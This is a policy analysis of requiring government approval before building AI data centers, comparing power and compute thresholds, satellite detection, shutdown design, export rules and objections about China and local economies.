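Singapore makes proposed data centers compete for approval. The government effectively stopped approving new ones in 2019 because they used so much electricity and land. In 2022 it invited proposals, and the next year it provisionally chose four, with a total capacity of about 80 MW. It considered their energy efficiency and what they would contribute to the economy. A country worried about AI could also consider safety, and companies might then compete to offer better shutdown equipment or easier inspections.

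However, a competition picks the best proposals available, even if all of them are dangerous. It also needs something scarce to award. Singapore is small and densely built, with a powerful planning system, whereas a company in the United States can look for land in fifty states. During and after Singapore's pause, many developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, where land and power were easier to get. This didn't defeat Singapore's purpose, which was to save its own electricity and land, but it would defeat a policy meant to prevent dangerous training, since a model trained in Johor could do the same harm as one trained in Singapore.

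### Where should the threshold be?

A 20 MW site could train a fairly powerful model in less than a month. At Colossus's ratio of 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, it could power about 13,300 accelerators. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed, the site would perform 5.3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ in about 22 days.

That total matters because the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A company could stay just under the bill's power limit and still train such a model every few weeks.

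Other reasonable assumptions make the time shorter. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 1 kilowatt per H100, which would give the site 20,000 accelerators and cut the time to about two weeks. Scher and colleagues assume that developers can use half of an H100's speed at a lower numerical precision, which they call realistic but optimistic. With that assumption and 13,300 accelerators, the site would need nine days.

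At the original speed, the same site would need about three years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A 20 MW threshold would therefore cover any single site that could train a leading model in a reasonable time, but it would miss some sites that could train a model above the EU's line. To make training such a model take at least a year at any unapproved site, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to about 1.2 MW.

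| Rule | What it requires above the threshold | H100-class accelerators | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | A declared, monitored site | 16 | 0.024 MW | 50 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | A license | 100 | 0.15 MW | 8 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | A license | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 290 days |
| The moratorium bill's 20 MW test | No construction or upgrades | 13,300 | 20 MW | 22 days |
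| The 2023 executive order (revoked) | A report to the government | 100,000 | 150 MW | 3 days |

The table assumes 1.5 kilowatts and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each accelerator. The power threshold in the moratorium bill is more than 800 times the treaty's limit. Sixteen H100s would draw about 24 kilowatts, and one standard Nvidia rack holds more than four times as many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a load of 100 kilowatts is typical of mid-size commercial customers, of which the United States has millions. Any power threshold low enough to cover 16 accelerators would also cover a huge number of shops and offices. To enforce a limit that low, officials would have to track chip sales and inspect the places where the chips went.

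A lower threshold also means many more sites to review. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Most weren't built for AI, but a regulator would have to check. A few specialists could study dozens of proposals a year in depth, but they could give thousands only a cursory review.

Companies could also divide a project among several sites. The moratorium bill adds together only sites that are physically connected, so its power test would treat two 19 MW halls on opposite sides of a city as separate, even with a fast cable between them. Ten such halls could hold about 127,000 accelerators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) has a better definition, which counts thousands of high-end chips as one large cluster even if they are in many places. A law could copy it by adding up all the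 accelerators under one company's control, though it would be harder to determine who controls rented hardware.

Any fixed threshold will go out of date. If new chips did twice as much work per watt, a 20 MW site would reach 10²⁵ operations in 11 days instead of 22. Limits on total operations will also go out of date, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. A law would need to let the regulator adjust the threshold, preferably with a deadline for the legislature to confirm each change.

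### The case for deciding before construction

The first advantage is that large sites are easy to see. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. In its sample, it found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. The most useful clue is the cooling equipment. A building for 10,000 H100s can be only about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that would normally serve a much bigger building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

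A government could probably detect ordinary construction above 20 MW, even without the developer's cooperation. The evidence is weaker that it could detect a deliberately hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and they acknowledge that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single analysis. But a company building in the United States would need land, contractors and electrical equipment, and any of those suppliers could report it.

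Refusing a project is also much cheaper before construction, when the developer has paid for studies, lawyers and perhaps an option on land. If OpenAI's $32 billion site in Abilene took two years to build and spending was even, the amount at stake would grow by about $1.3 billion a month. At Shoreham, opponents prevailed only after the owner had finished building the plant. An early refusal would also meet less political pressure.

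This advantage disappears if the decision comes after work has started, as Port Washington's air permit did. So a law requiring approval to build would have to forbid groundbreaking until the regulator decides.

The third advantage is that the regulator can require shutdown equipment before construction begins. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete power cut as the reliable last resort for a monitored site, because an operator can switch off all the chips in one facility from a single point. Many existing campuses don't have such a point, for example because their emergency buttons are in separate rooms. In a new building, an architect can put the accelerators on different circuits from the cooling pumps, bring the controls for several halls together, and design the backup system so that it won't restart halted racks. Making the same changes in a working data center would mean shutting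 parts of it down.

A regulator could also make approval conditional on slow connections between groups of serving accelerators, separate buildings for training, or space for inspectors and their cameras. These conditions are the strongest argument for requiring approval to build. They would remain useful whatever the company decided to train, so the regulator wouldn't have to predict anything about AI models.

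### What officials can't know in advance

The strongest argument against requiring approval is that the regulator would be approving an unknown use. A company may not know what it will train in two years because it hasn't finished designing the model. Refusing a project is least disruptive early on, but officials also know the least about it then, so they would probably approve nearly everything or rely on the applicant's reputation.

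A regulator could limit this problem by approving a data center for a particular use. The approval might allow training runs up to a certain size and require a new application for larger ones, much as a nuclear operator needs a license amendment for some changes to its plant. Someone would then have to check the size of the runs for as long as the site operated, and such checks are most of the work involved in approval to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes training-run licenses that a developer might get only after passing an audit. Those licenses would come when there was a plan to examine.

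A company that is refused permission for a new campus could rent accelerators in an existing one, or stop serving some customers and use that hardware for training. The refusal would still slow it down, because the largest training runs need more accelerators every year. A determined company with several large sites might be delayed by months but still finish the project.

Some developers would build abroad, as they did in Johor. Training sites can move more easily than serving sites because distance from users doesn't slow a training run. The moratorium bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of American chips, computers and networking equipment to AI data centers in any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands from Congress. No country is likely to have a comparable set of rules on AI products, union jobs, electricity bills and community consent when the bill takes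 effect, so the ban would probably cover almost the whole world, including US allies.

That would make it hard to move a project, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. But it would give every other government a reason to buy from Huawei or develop its own chips. A narrower rule could require only that the destination country review large training sites for AI risk. Allies could adopt that without copying American labor policy, and US officials could enforce it through the existing system of export licenses.

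People can also use an approval requirement to settle other disputes. The moratorium bill covers wages and electricity prices as well as human survival. These are legitimate concerns, but each added condition gives another group a reason to block a data center, or to keep the freeze in place after someone has dealt with the AI risk. The Senate's energy bill had a similar problem in November, when Oregon's two senators held up the final vote while they sought amendments, including a ban on data centers on public land. An official with a grudge against a company could delay its application without refusing it.

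Congress could reduce this danger by allowing refusals only because of AI risk and setting a deadline for decisions. It would also have to decide what happens when the regulator misses the deadline. If silence counted as approval, as it does in Texas for some direct connections to power plants, companies could get approval by overwhelming a small office with applications. If silence counted as refusal, officials could block a project by ignoring it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep construction on hold after the deadline but let the developer ask a court to order a decision within a few weeks. Waiting for approval to build does less harm than waiting for a license to run, because no running service would stop.

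### Would China pull ahead?

Opponents of the moratorium say it would hand the lead in AI to China. Reason quotes Adam Thierer calling the bill a "declaration of war on computation in America". Senator John Fetterman called such a moratorium "China First", and Warner called it "idiocy", even though his own Secure AI Act would increase government oversight of models. Both are Democrats, so their party's new majorities don't guarantee the bill's success.

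Their argument is strong against an indefinite freeze by one country. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They conclude that the halt must cover all countries. The bill's export ban would slow China's purchases of American hardware, but it wouldn't affect chips that Huawei makes or that smugglers have already delivered.

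Sanders could reply that the leading American companies have said they might slow down if others did. The bill quotes Dario Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down, and says Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause on similar terms. Those statements support an international agreement much more than a domestic freeze. The freeze might still help start negotiations, but it would also give up something the United States could have offered in return for a Chinese pause.

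The argument is weaker against case-by-case approval, because most projects would presumably go ahead. The United States has so much more AI computing power than China that refusing an occasional site wouldn't put China ahead. Delay would be a bigger problem. A six-month review would make a two-year project 25% longer if construction had to wait for it. But developers in some regions already wait about nine months for a grid study, and the two reviews could happen at the same time. If the AI review finished first, it wouldn't further delay a company that was also waiting for power.

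Reason also reports economic objections. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says tax revenue from data centers helped Loudoun County, Virginia, reduce its car tax. Reason's Christian Britschgi adds that data center owners pay for new power generation, which can lower electricity prices for everyone else. A national freeze would cause a large loss of these benefits. Under case-by-case approval, a community would lose them only if the regulator refused its project, and even then the developer might be able to build a smaller data center there or one that only ran existing models.

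Reason also objects that towns can already turn data centers away, so a national rule would take the choice from them. The freeze would do that by stopping projects that local people wanted. But towns have little incentive or legal power to consider AI risk. A national approval limited to AI risk would still let towns refuse a data center because of its noise or water use, and it would leave AI risk to officials who could hire people to assess it.
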